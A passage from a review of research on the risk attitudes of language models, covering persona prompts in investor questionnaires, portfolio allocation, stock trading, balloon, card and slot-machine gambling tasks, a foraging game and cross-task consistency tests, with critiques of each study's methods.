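The company descriptions also affect the score. A model playing a very open person might pick Sapphire for its new technology, and the team would count that as risk-taking. If it played an agreeable person and chose Ruby for environmental reasons, the team would count that as caution.

The human evidence for the comparison is even weaker, because no people did the investment task. The expected link between conscientiousness and risk comes from Nicholson and colleagues, whose participants reported their own risk-taking. In the closest human experiment, by Balasuriya and colleagues, no Big Five trait predicted how risky people's simulated portfolios were. By that standard, a model is less like people if its simulated investments follow all five traits.

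Borman and colleagues also argue that a model repeating associations from its training would do better on the survey, which uses questions from published studies, than on a new task. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out stereotypes, because a model could apply a common idea like "anxious people avoid risky investments" to companies it has never seen. A fairer comparison would give GPT-4 and people the same choice among the five companies, both as a survey question and as a simulation.

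### An investor questionnaire with risk personas

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) tested personas with an investor questionnaire from the US broker Charles Schwab. Five questions make up a risk score: investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, investments owned, reaction to a loss and preferred balance of risk and return. Two more make up a time-horizon score: how long the money will stay invested and how long the investor will then take to spend it.

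The team put the questions one at a time to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024, and repeated the questionnaire 100 times for each persona. The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor", and the risk personas replaced that line with, for example, "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual". These are the average scores, where a higher number means more risk or a longer horizon:

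| | GPT-4o: risk | GPT-4o: horizon | Gemini: risk | Gemini: horizon | Llama: risk | Llama: horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 24.68 | 16.86 | 20.00 | 18.00 | 19.68 | 17.69 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 12.31 | 9.70 | 18.00 | 8.95 | 17.62 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 14.10 | 17.90 | 18.00 | 21.83 | 16.74 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 17.78 | 34.00 | 10.00 | 38.53 | 16.74 |

By default, GPT-4o fell into Schwab's "moderately aggressive" category and varied the most from run to run. Gemini and Llama fell into the moderate category, and Gemini gave the same answers in all 100 runs.

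All three models scored near 10 with the risk-averse persona, near 20 with the risk-neutral one and between 34 and 39 with the risk-seeking one. This agreement is unsurprising, because one question asks whether the investor's willingness to take risks is below average, average or above average, and the answer is already in the persona. The question about balancing risk and return is nearly as direct.

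The risk-neutral scores suggest that the models used the everyday sense of "risk-neutral". An investor who is risk-neutral in the economic sense prefers the high-risk, high-return option whenever it pays more on average, and so should score near the top. The risk-neutral persona instead scored in the middle, and for GPT-4o and Gemini it scored below the model's default.

GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer horizon score than the risk-averse one, Gemini gave it a much shorter one, and Llama hardly distinguished between them. Cho and colleagues found this surprising. The persona contains nothing about time horizon, though, so each model had to assume one. Both directions make sense, because an investor with decades to recover from losses can take more risk, while a speculator may want quick profits. Gemini gave the same answer for all three personas about how long the money would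 stay invested, so its lower score came entirely from how quickly the risk-seeking investor would spend the money afterwards.

### Age, wealth and experience

Cho and colleagues also used personas that don't mention risk. These are the average risk scores:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 30s | 26.97 | 24.00 | 20.31 |
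| In their 40s | 23.32 | 22.00 | 20.97 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Professional experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

Risk scores generally fell with age, by about 10 points in GPT-4o but only 3 in Gemini. Horizon scores also fell in all three models. GPT-4o's dropped from 17.96 for investors in their 20s to 12.83 for those in their 50s, Gemini's from 18 to 15, and Llama's from 17.46 to 14.99. This agreement supports the explanation above for the models' earlier disagreement, because age obviously affects how long someone can leave money invested, while being "risk-seeking" has no obvious effect.

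The inexperienced investor persona scored lower than the risk-averse one in all three models. The risk score includes investment knowledge and investments owned, and someone who has never invested will score low on both, so a score of 10 can reflect either caution or inexperience. The wealth personas have the same problem, because people with little money own fewer investments.

### What each design can test

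A model can pass Cho and colleagues' test with risk personas by restating its prompt in the questionnaire's vocabulary. Restating the prompt isn't enough in Borman and colleagues' simulation, because "Conscientiousness: High" doesn't name a company and the model has to connect the trait to risk on its own. A change in the simulation is therefore better evidence that a persona affects behavior it doesn't describe, even if the connection is a stereotype. The model also has to make the connection with the age personas and with the biographies that *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) pairs with a choice between stocks and bonds.

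This indirectness may weaken the effect. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) calls Big Five traits useful for describing personality but weak predictors of specific behaviour, and notes that correlations between traits and behaviour in people rarely exceed about 0.20.

### Dividing a client's money

Dividing a sum of money reveals more than choosing one company or ticking an answer. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 act as financial advisers and allocate a client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The risk attitude here is the client's, not the model's. The 1,000 invented clients varied in age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and stated risk tolerance, and their numerical characteristics were almost uncorrelated.

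Ross and Lo fitted statistical models that predict the allocations from the client profiles, then measured how much each characteristic contributed. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o's equity allocations and 55% for those of the full GPT-5.4. These percentages measure how much the prediction relies on risk tolerance, not how much of the portfolio changes with it. The language models generally gave equities to clients labelled aggressive and bonds to those labelled conservative. When the models had to search the web first, the equity figures fell only slightly, to 81% and 51%. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues also found in a 2025 study of 32 models that recommendations followed stated risk tolerance, but regarded this as broadly appropriate.

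A risk word in the prompt therefore affects actual allocations, at least in these OpenAI models. It also seems to weaken the effect of indirect evidence such as age. GPT-4o's questionnaire score fell by a third between the 20s and 50s personas when age was the only information given about the investor. Age had much less effect for Ross and Lo's clients, who also had a stated risk tolerance. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), however, which simulates people who follow a model's advice throughout their lives, the recommended share in equities averaged around 65% and declined after about age 45.

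The allocations were also coarse. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, so a persona with a small effect might not change a portfolio at all.

### Picking and trading stocks

In *AlphaAgents*, Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025) at the asset manager BlackRock used GPT-4o to pick from 15 technology stocks. Agents specialising in company reports, news and share prices debated each stock until they agreed to buy or sell. The researchers wrote the investor's risk tolerance into the agents' instructions. Risk-averse agents chose fewer stocks. Risk-seeking agents chose almost the same stocks as risk-neutral agents, and the researchers dropped the risk-seeking agents from the evaluation.

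GPT-4o had separated the same two labels by 17 points on Schwab's questionnaire. It had less room to do so in the stock-picking task, because the risk-neutral price specialist already kept the whole benchmark portfolio and every chosen stock got an equal weight. A bolder agent could neither add stocks nor bet more on the volatile ones. Equal weights are also a problem for a cautious agent, because a portfolio of a few stocks is less diversified. Zhao and colleagues write that caution limited the downside, but in the caption of their performance chart they note larger drawdowns (falls from a peak) for the risk-averse portfolios.

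Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, tested the same investor profiles in gambles and in portfolio decisions, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loss-averse profile describes someone who focuses on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful. In the gambles, this profile produced a loss aversion of 3.00, compared with 1.12 for a "rational" profile and their human benchmark of 2.25.

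The portfolio task measured the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. The loss-averse profile raised the disposition ratio from 0.06 to 0.21, about a tenth of the way to the human benchmark of 1.60, whereas it overshot the human figure in the other task. Yee and Koh report a correlation of 0.42 between the two measures and infer that a common parameter governs both. But they pooled all models and profiles, so the correlation could arise merely because the loss-averse profile raised both measures. The disposition results were also unstable when they split the data in half.

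Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *THEATRON*, had language models trade either Apple or Tesla stock over 102 trading days in 2025. Each day, the model received prices, news and company filings and chose to buy, hold or sell, where "hold" meant taking no position until the next day. The team tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 360 runs, the model was given one persona throughout, that of an overconfident, loss-averse or herding investor. Another 40 runs used no persona.

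With a plain persona prompt, every persona significantly changed the actions of every model on both stocks. Overconfident personas traded more, by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. Herding personas followed the recent price direction more often, by 32.3 to 66.7 points. In 15 of 16 comparisons, switching personas made more difference than paraphrasing the same persona, so the effects didn't depend on one choice of words.

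Loss aversion was the exception. Wang and colleagues tested whether a loss-averse persona made a model more likely to skip trading on the day after a loss than on the day after a gain. The effect relative to no persona ranged from −61.9 to +33.1 points, and none of the eight results was significant. Trading more is the most obvious way to act "overconfident", and a model can do it every day without looking at the market, whereas the loss-aversion test required the model to react to its own results.

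Some of the apparently consistent behaviour was repetition. On Tesla, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the overconfident persona and no other guidance produced the same 102 actions in all five runs, never switching. GPT-5.4-mini's final returns varied widely even with the same persona and the same news, with standard deviations of 15% on Apple and 22% on Tesla. Neither a worked example nor step-by-step reasoning reliably fixed the repetition or the variability.

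*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from a year-long simulation with S&P 500 stocks. Every ten trading days, its agents reviewed their returns and the traits they had been assigned, then decided whether to change trading style. Their decisions only partly matched what behavioural finance predicts for those traits.

Developers can enforce a portfolio's risk limits in code instead of relying on a persona to respect them. *OpenPM* (2026) describes a system that does this by translating the risk word into numerical limits once, before any trading. "Conservative" allows at most 5% in any one stock and requires 10% in cash, while "aggressive" allows up to 25% per stock. A model still has to interpret free-form descriptions such as "a cautious retiree", and the system uses a "balanced" setting when the model is unsure or the description contradicts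 itself.

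## Sequential gambling and foraging tasks

In the trading experiment with Apple and Tesla shares, personas changed how often models traded but did not reliably change how they reacted to their own losses. Games with many rounds allow a closer look at these reactions. Someone who prices a single lottery knows the odds and decides once, but a player in a repeated game may have to learn the odds from results, can often change the stake after a win or a loss, and has to decide when to stop. A persona could affect any of these decisions, and small changes can add up over a session.

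### Balloons and cards

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), each pump of a balloon earns the player money. The player can cash out at any time but loses that money if the balloon bursts first. *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, a study of people, set each balloon's burst point by randomly drawing a number from 1 to 128, with all numbers equally likely.

Suppose there are N possible burst points and the player always aims for k pumps. The balloon survives if its burst point is above k, which has a probability of (N − k)/N. If each pump earns one point, the average earnings per balloon are:

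k × (N − k)/N

Average earnings are highest when the target number of pumps, k, is half the number of possible burst points, N. With 128 burst points, the best target is 64 pumps, which earns 32 points on average. Aiming for 32 or 96 pumps earns only 24.

A player who decides one pump at a time should also stop after 64 pumps. After 63 pumps, 65 burst points are still possible. With one of them, the next pump would lose the player's 63 points, and with the other 64 it would add one point, so pumping is just worthwhile. After 64 pumps, the next pump would lose 64 points with one burst point and add one point with only 63.

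People typically make about half the optimal number of pumps, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. Players usually don't know how the burst points are distributed, so they may stop early because they expect balloons to burst sooner than they do, rather than because they are risk averse. *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART* describes a version that avoids this problem by having players enter a number of pumps in advance and telling them that 64 is ideal. These instructions would create a new problem with a language model, which could just copy the number.

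In the Columbia Card Task (CCT), players know the odds. *Jokers in the deck* (Kapadia, Tang and John, 2026) describes a round with 32 face-down cards, in which the player knows how many are loss cards, how many points each gain card adds and how many a loss card subtracts. A loss card ends the round, but the player keeps the earlier gains. Someone who turns over ten gain cards worth 30 points each and then a loss card worth −750 ends with −450.

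The best number of cards to turn over depends on these amounts. With one loss card, gains of 30 points and a loss of 750, a risk-neutral player turns over six cards. Before the sixth, 27 cards remain, and the 26 gain cards are worth a total of 780 points, slightly more than the possible loss. Before the seventh, the total gain and the possible loss are equal. If each gain card pays only 10 points, even the first card isn't worth turning over.

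The card task has a "hot" version, in which players turn over one card at a time and see each result, and a "cold" version, in which they choose a number of cards in advance. In *Confounding dynamic risk taking propensity with a momentum prognostic strategy*, people turned over about 27 cards on average in the hot version and 13 in the cold one. But the hot version may have encouraged them to continue. *Deliberative and Affective Risky Decisions in Teenagers* points out that the loss cards always came last in the original hot task, so players saw a long run of gains. If the loss cards were placed randomly, an average of 27 would be hard to reach, because a player who never chose to stop would find even a single loss card after about 16 cards on average.

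This choice of format also matters for language models. When a model plays step by step instead of committing to one number in advance, each new prompt includes its earlier results and it has to decide again. It can then react to a winning streak or simply repeat its last answer.

Without a persona, older models handled BART badly. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 models a set of psychology experiments and found that in BART they either took no risk or risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version scored equally well, although one took no risk and the other risked everything. A cautious persona can't make a model that already refuses to pump more cautious, so an experiment with such a model could miss a real effect.

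### Rich and poor gamblers

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each session lasted at most 50 rounds, and in each round the model could bet any amount up to its balance or stop.

Each of the three machines paid double the stake for a win. The fair machine gave a 50% chance of winning and the biased one 35%. The third started at 40% and added five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The prompt didn't tell the model how its machine worked. Dubedy ran 50 sessions for each combination of persona and machine, and recorded 6,950 decisions in total.

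| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds | Median rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" | 1.1 | 1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk" | 7.8 | 5 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation" | 37.4 | 50 |

These counts include the round when the model decides to stop, so the rich persona hardly gambled. It seems to have placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions, at about $100 each, or 1% of its balance. The poor persona's average bet was $6.74, or 13.5% of its starting balance. Judging by the number of bets, it chose to stop in about five of its 150 sessions. The others must have ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out, so the mean of 37.4 rounds partly reflects those limits.

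Dubedy interprets the results through prospect theory, in which people who see themselves as facing losses take more risks. The poor persona supposedly sees itself this way. But the personas' goals alone could produce the same order of session lengths. Every slot machine bet is an "unnecessary risk", so the rich persona's prompt is close to an instruction not to play, while the poor persona's prompt includes an instruction to take risks.

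Dubedy replies that the prompt does not specify the details. It instructs the poor persona to take calculated risks, but not to play sessions 34 times as long as the rich persona's or to label its strategy "risk-seeking" in 85% of rounds. This is true, and GPT-4.1 did have to translate a general goal into bets, but the length of the sessions is weak evidence of anything beyond that goal. The instruction to take risks is present in every round, with no guidance on when to stop. A model with a 1% chance of stopping in each round would play about 40 of the 50 rounds if its money lasted, and a model with a 90% chance would play 1.1. A stable inclination to bet or not to bet, repeated over up to 50 rounds, can therefore produce the 34-fold difference.

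The "calculated" part of the instruction seems to have had much less influence. The biased machine returns an average of 70 cents per dollar bet, so a player who worked this out would leave. Yet the poor persona played the longest on all three machines. GPT-4.1 rated the fair machine's fairness at 60 out of 100 and the biased machine's at 54, a small difference for such different odds. The poor persona's risk ratings were almost unrelated to how many rounds it played, with a correlation of 0.03.

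An earlier result makes it doubtful that poverty itself caused the gambling. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o wealth personas without goals, the poorer investor answered their questionnaire more cautiously. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the goals in Dubedy's prompts are a simple explanation for their opposite results. Dubedy acknowledges that the starting balances, which differ by a factor of 200, are a confound. Swapping the rich and poor personas' goals while keeping their balances would show whether the goals or the balances matter more.

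Dubedy also finds that the model's stated uncertainty best distinguished decisions to stop from decisions to play. This largely compares personas, because the poor persona made most of the bets and the other two made nearly all the decisions to stop.

### Choosing the stake without a persona

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, changed the rules of the game instead of the player's identity. Six models started with $100 at a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. Each bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best decision was to stop immediately. The paper uses "addiction-like" only for patterns of behaviour such as chasing losses, and doesn't claim that models feel cravings.

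In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model chose its own stake, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, with various combinations of additional sentences about goals, odds and hidden patterns:

| | Bankrupt: fixed bet | Bankrupt: chosen bet | Mean rounds: fixed bet | Mean rounds: chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
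| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose the stake than when bets were fixed, but this comparison can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of bet size. A model that can bet $100 can lose everything in one round, while losing $100 in fixed $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, which is longer than any model played on average with fixed bets.

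Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the fixed bet equal to the highest bet the model could choose in the other version, and tested four levels from $10 to $70. Averaged over the three models, bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model chose its bet. In a larger run, GPT-4o mini placed smaller bets but many more of them when it could choose the amount. Even when it could bet up to $70, it bet about $15 to $20 on average and played for 17 to 20 rounds.

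A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B tested which part of the freedom matters:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt |
|---|---|
| Fixed stake of $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Model chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model chooses again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Almost the entire increase came from letting the model choose again after seeing a result. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is dangerous because it allows models to chase their losses. However, the betting rule also affected whether the models played at all. In a repeat of the comparison, switching from fixed to revisable bets raised bankruptcy from 6% to 82% in Llama and from 1% to 15% in Gemma. But Llama had placed a bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games, and Gemma in only 21.

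So being free to choose the stake changes behaviour even without a persona, and in Llama 3.1 8B the change is very large. An experimenter who tested this model with a cautious persona under one betting rule could learn very little about how often it goes bankrupt under another.

The evidence for loss-chasing is less clear than the evidence on bankruptcy. Lee and colleagues measured the share of the remaining balance that a model bet, and how much this share rose after a loss. It rose by 58% when models chose their stakes and by 10% when they couldn't. The 10% rise is purely mechanical, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but about 11% of $90. This effect is larger for larger bets. A model that bets $50 of its $100, loses and bets $50 again has doubled its share without raising its stake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this effect and treat their measure as one of exposure to risk.

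The result after wins is easier to interpret, because an unchanged bet is a smaller share of the balance after a win. When models could choose their stakes, the share they bet still rose by 28% on average. This figure overstates the typical reaction because Lee and colleagues counted every fall in the share as zero, but it still shows that models often raised their bets after winning.

### Goals that keep moving

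A single sentence about goals also had a large effect. Lee and colleagues tested it in a second game, where each round the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with 50% probability, 3.6 times with 25% and 9 times with 10%. All three lost 10% of the stake on average, so the choice among them depended only on how much variability the model accepted.

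Some prompts told the model to set its own target amount and base its decisions on it. Pooled over the six models, the bankruptcy rate was about 36% with this instruction and 19% without it. The instruction raised the rate from 16% to 50% in GPT-4o mini but only from 10.6% to 10.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Telling the model to maximise its reward made no difference in this game. Models with a target also chose the most variable gamble more often, although cut-off replies make the exact shares for the GPT models unreliable.

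The targets didn't work as stopping points. Models raised their targets during 25% to 37% of games with the instruction and almost never without it, counting only goals they stated outright.

The instruction gives the model a reason to gamble without mentioning risk. A model with $100 and a target of $150 can't reach it by leaving. In a game that loses money on average, a few large bets also give a better chance of reaching a distant target than many small ones, which slowly use up the balance. The instruction may have changed what the model was trying to achieve without changing its attitude to risk. The same may be true of Dubedy's poor persona, whose goal was to improve its financial situation.

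Lee and colleagues also looked for a shared cause of risky bets inside Llama and Gemma. They used activation steering, with a direction built from rounds in which the models bet boldly for their situation and rounds in which they bet cautiously. Steering raised both models' bets. In Gemma, directions of this kind also had the predicted effect in seven of ten combinations across different games, one short of the eight the team had set in advance as its criterion for success. The causes of risky bets therefore seem to be partly, but not entirely, shared between games.

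### Foraging near a predator

In the slot-machine experiment, the rich persona's goal nearly specified its behavior. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* describes personas that refer to risk in general, without mentioning the game. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose one of nine locations in each of 120 rounds. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9. Higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator, and an attack deducted 10 points. The model was given each location's reward value but had to learn the chance of an attack from its results. There were two predators with different patterns.

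The researchers estimated risk attitude from the choices. In their model, a location with reward r and an estimated chance V of staying safe has this value:

V × r^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

A chooser with θ = 1 is risk-neutral, one with a lower θ is risk-averse, and one with a higher θ is risk-seeking. Suppose location 3 is safe 80% of the time and location 6 is safe 50% of the time. With θ = 1, their values are 5.2 and 13, so location 6 is better. With θ = 0.33, the values are about 1.2 and 0.6, so location 3 is better.

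The researchers tested eight personas, with 50 simulated players (agents) for each. Apart from one shorter text, each persona combines an opinion about risk with an intention for risky choices:

| Persona, shortened | Mean θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise, so take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise, so lean towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best, so weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
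| Take the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile, so lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile, so lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile, so go for the bold option | 1.46 |

The average for 764 people was 0.74. The personas clearly shifted the model's choices in both directions, even though it had to apply a general statement to a new game. All the personas that moved beyond location 1 went further when they faced the less dangerous predator, so experience still affected their choices.

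But the model seems to have responded mainly to the direction given in the last part of the persona and hardly to its strength. Both cautious personas kept every agent at location 1 in every round. The three that favoured the "bold" or "bolder" option had nearly the same θ, and the word "moderate" made no visible difference.

The persona in the third row tells agents to pursue the highest average payoff, which almost exactly describes a risk-neutral chooser. Yet its agents were so cautious that the researchers used it as the "averse" persona in their main experiment. When playing alone in that experiment, these agents earned 7.7 points per round, while agents with the bold persona earned 14.7. A persona's wording is evidently not a reliable guide to the risk attitude it induces.

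### Big Five wording in the same game

Before choosing these personas, the researchers compared three ways of writing them in a smaller pilot, with five levels of each and ten agents per level. Average θ ranged from 0.00 to 1.34 for the statements combining an opinion with an intention, from 0.00 to 1.35 for direct descriptions such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and from 0.07 to 0.92 for descriptions based on Big Five traits.

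The broad trait descriptions therefore also affected behavior in a gambling-like task, but they moved θ over only about 63% of the range that the other two wordings covered, and they never made the average agent risk-seeking. Similarly, in the lottery experiment, greater openness made GPT-4o less risk-averse but not risk-seeking.

The researchers also object that Big Five wording changed how agents learned. They estimated a learning rate, which measures how strongly an agent revises its estimates after each result, and a second parameter for how far it applies a result to neighbouring locations. Both did change with the Big Five level. But they changed with the other two kinds of persona as well, and the learning rate changed more:

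| Wording | Learning rate | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion and intention | 0.10–0.73 | 0.00–0.70 |
| Direct description | 0.20–0.95 | 0.00–0.70 |
| Big Five | 0.59–1.00 | 0.00–0.74 |

These estimates may be poor measures of how well the agents learn, because the personas may have changed the agents' opportunities to learn more than their ability to do so. An agent that stays at location 1 gets no information about the other locations, and the fitted learning rate for the two most cautious personas in the main validation was exactly zero.

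In the main experiment, the two agents in each pair chose locations separately and then foraged at the midpoint. The agents reacted less to results than people did. With the distance from the partner held constant, people's next choice was 0.36 of a location further back after an attack than after a successful round, while the agents' was only 0.04 further back. The agents did adapt to each other over time, with cautious ones moving forward and bold ones moving back, so an induced attitude can shift with a partner even if it responds little to losses.

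### Anxious prompts and slot machines with unknown payoffs

A prompt can induce an emotion without describing a personality or mentioning risk. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write about 100 words on something that made it feel "sad and anxious", something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They then put one of these texts before a questionnaire or a game.

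On an anxiety questionnaire with answers from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones. It also played 200 ten-round games of a two-armed bandit after each of nine texts. In this game, the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs, and can either exploit the machine that looks better so far or explore the other one.

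Coda-Forno and colleagues distinguished two kinds of exploration. In random exploration, choices become less consistent when the player is uncertain about the payoffs. In directed exploration, the player deliberately picks the machine it knows less about. The anxious texts led the model to do more of both kinds of exploration, exploit less, and earn less than the happy texts did.

This doesn't mean that anxiety made GPT-3.5 more risk-seeking, because exploring can be a way to reduce uncertainty, and careless choices look like random exploration. Anxious people could plausibly explore less because they dislike uncertainty, or more because they value information. The effect on directed exploration was also small.

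Anxiety may not have been responsible, either. The analysis of exploration compares the anxious texts only with the happy ones, so the happy texts could have caused the whole difference. The analysis of earnings includes a neutral condition, but the reported statistics are contradictory. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that the anxious and neutral conditions did not differ significantly, yet they report a p-value of .003 for the difference.

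Later tests of neurotic personas used other formats and were inconclusive. Neuroticism had no significant effect on how GPT-4o priced gains or losses in lotteries. In Borman and colleagues' investment simulation, neuroticism made GPT-4 choose safer companies but spend less time on research, whereas the anxious texts had made GPT-3.5 explore more.

Wording unrelated to the player's emotions also affects exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that language models in bandit games explored less when the available actions had informative names, which helped when the names matched the payoffs and severely hurt when they didn't. Negative rewards also led to substantially more exploration than equivalent positive ones. In the anxiety experiment, the machines' average payoffs were centred on zero, so GPT-3.5 would often have seen negative rewards whatever text came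 first. The anxious and happy texts might have had a different effect if every payoff had been positive.

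## The same model or persona measured on several tasks

A neurotic persona left GPT-4o's lottery prices unchanged but made GPT-4 choose safer companies to invest in. The two experiments differed in the task, the model, the persona's wording and the scoring, and any of these could explain the different results. To find out whether a risk attitude carries over from one task to another, researchers have to give several tasks to the same model with the same persona.

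Researchers who measure the same model or persona on several tasks can check for three kinds of consistency. The first is whether a model gives the same answer when it gets the same question again. The second is whether models or personas keep their order across tasks. If one persona takes more risk than another with lotteries, it should also take more with a portfolio, even if both are more careful with the portfolio. The third is whether self-reports match behaviour, so that a model that describes itself as cautious also acts cautiously. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. For example, if a model always puts half its money in shares, whatever its persona, its answers are perfectly repeatable but its personas can't be ranked by risk.

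### Drones, patients and portfolios

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave three tasks to 100 people and to six models without personas. In one, the player steers a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. In another, the player decides how urgently a patient with changing vital signs needs care. In the third, the player divides money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. The player also rates the danger in each task from 0 to 100.

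These ratings help to separate how much danger a model perceives from how much it accepts. If two models both rate the danger at 60, the one that decides more boldly is more willing to take risks. A curve fitted for each model predicts its decision, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), at every danger rating. The curve's average height measures the model's risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly the model's decisions respond to danger.

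To test repetition, the team ran low-, moderate- and high-risk versions of each task 30 times per model, with no memory of earlier runs. These are averages over the three tasks:

| | Spread of danger ratings | Share of most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
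| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

The spread is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average rating. The last column compares only runs with similar danger ratings. Most models answered consistently across runs, but Qwen3 Max's ratings varied widely in the drone task (a spread of 51.6%), and Grok 4 made its most common triage decision only 66% of the time.

The team then ran 100 trials per task with randomly varied conditions and ranked the six models by risk attitude. The ranking was the same in the triage and portfolio tasks. In the drone task, Grok 4 went from the most cautious model to the boldest, and the other five kept their order. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across the three tasks, but only after excluding Grok 4. With Grok 4 included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either other task is 0.33.

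Dropping a model that doesn't fit after seeing the results usually weakens a claim considerably, but it does so less here because only 26 of the 720 possible drone rankings, or about 4%, could be made to match the other tasks by removing a single model. The triage and portfolio rankings agreed without any exclusion. Still, the rankings cover only six models.

The drone task is also the weakest measure of the three. The model rates the danger after the flight, so a bad flight could raise the rating. The caution score compares vertical moves with forward moves, but a model must also move vertically to get around walls. Grok 4's odd position may therefore reflect how it flies rather than how much risk it accepts.

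A stable order is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't predict how much risk a model will take in a new task. The slopes of the curves did not keep their order across tasks, so a model that reacted strongly to danger in one task didn't necessarily do so in another. The models also differed from each other much less than the 100 people did.

### One gamble in many settings

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, 2026) gave nine models the same task in different settings. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and the team estimated each model's certainty equivalent. The study used no questionnaires or sequences of bets, so its results show how a risk attitude carries over between settings but not between task formats.

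In the basic test, models chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral chooser gambles when the sure amount is 9 or less. If it takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options have equal expected value, its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5. Among full-size OpenAI models, the estimated certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

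The team then reworded the question in 37 ways and added irrelevant sentences in 31 other versions. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 0.86 tokens across the rewordings, even excluding the most extreme fifth. It shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the prompt presented all the sure amounts together or one at a time. A larger number means a larger shift, so these figures contradict the paper's description of Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others.

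Larger changes to the setting had more effect. These are the certainty equivalents of six of the models when the tokens went to different recipients:

| | The model itself | Another AI | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
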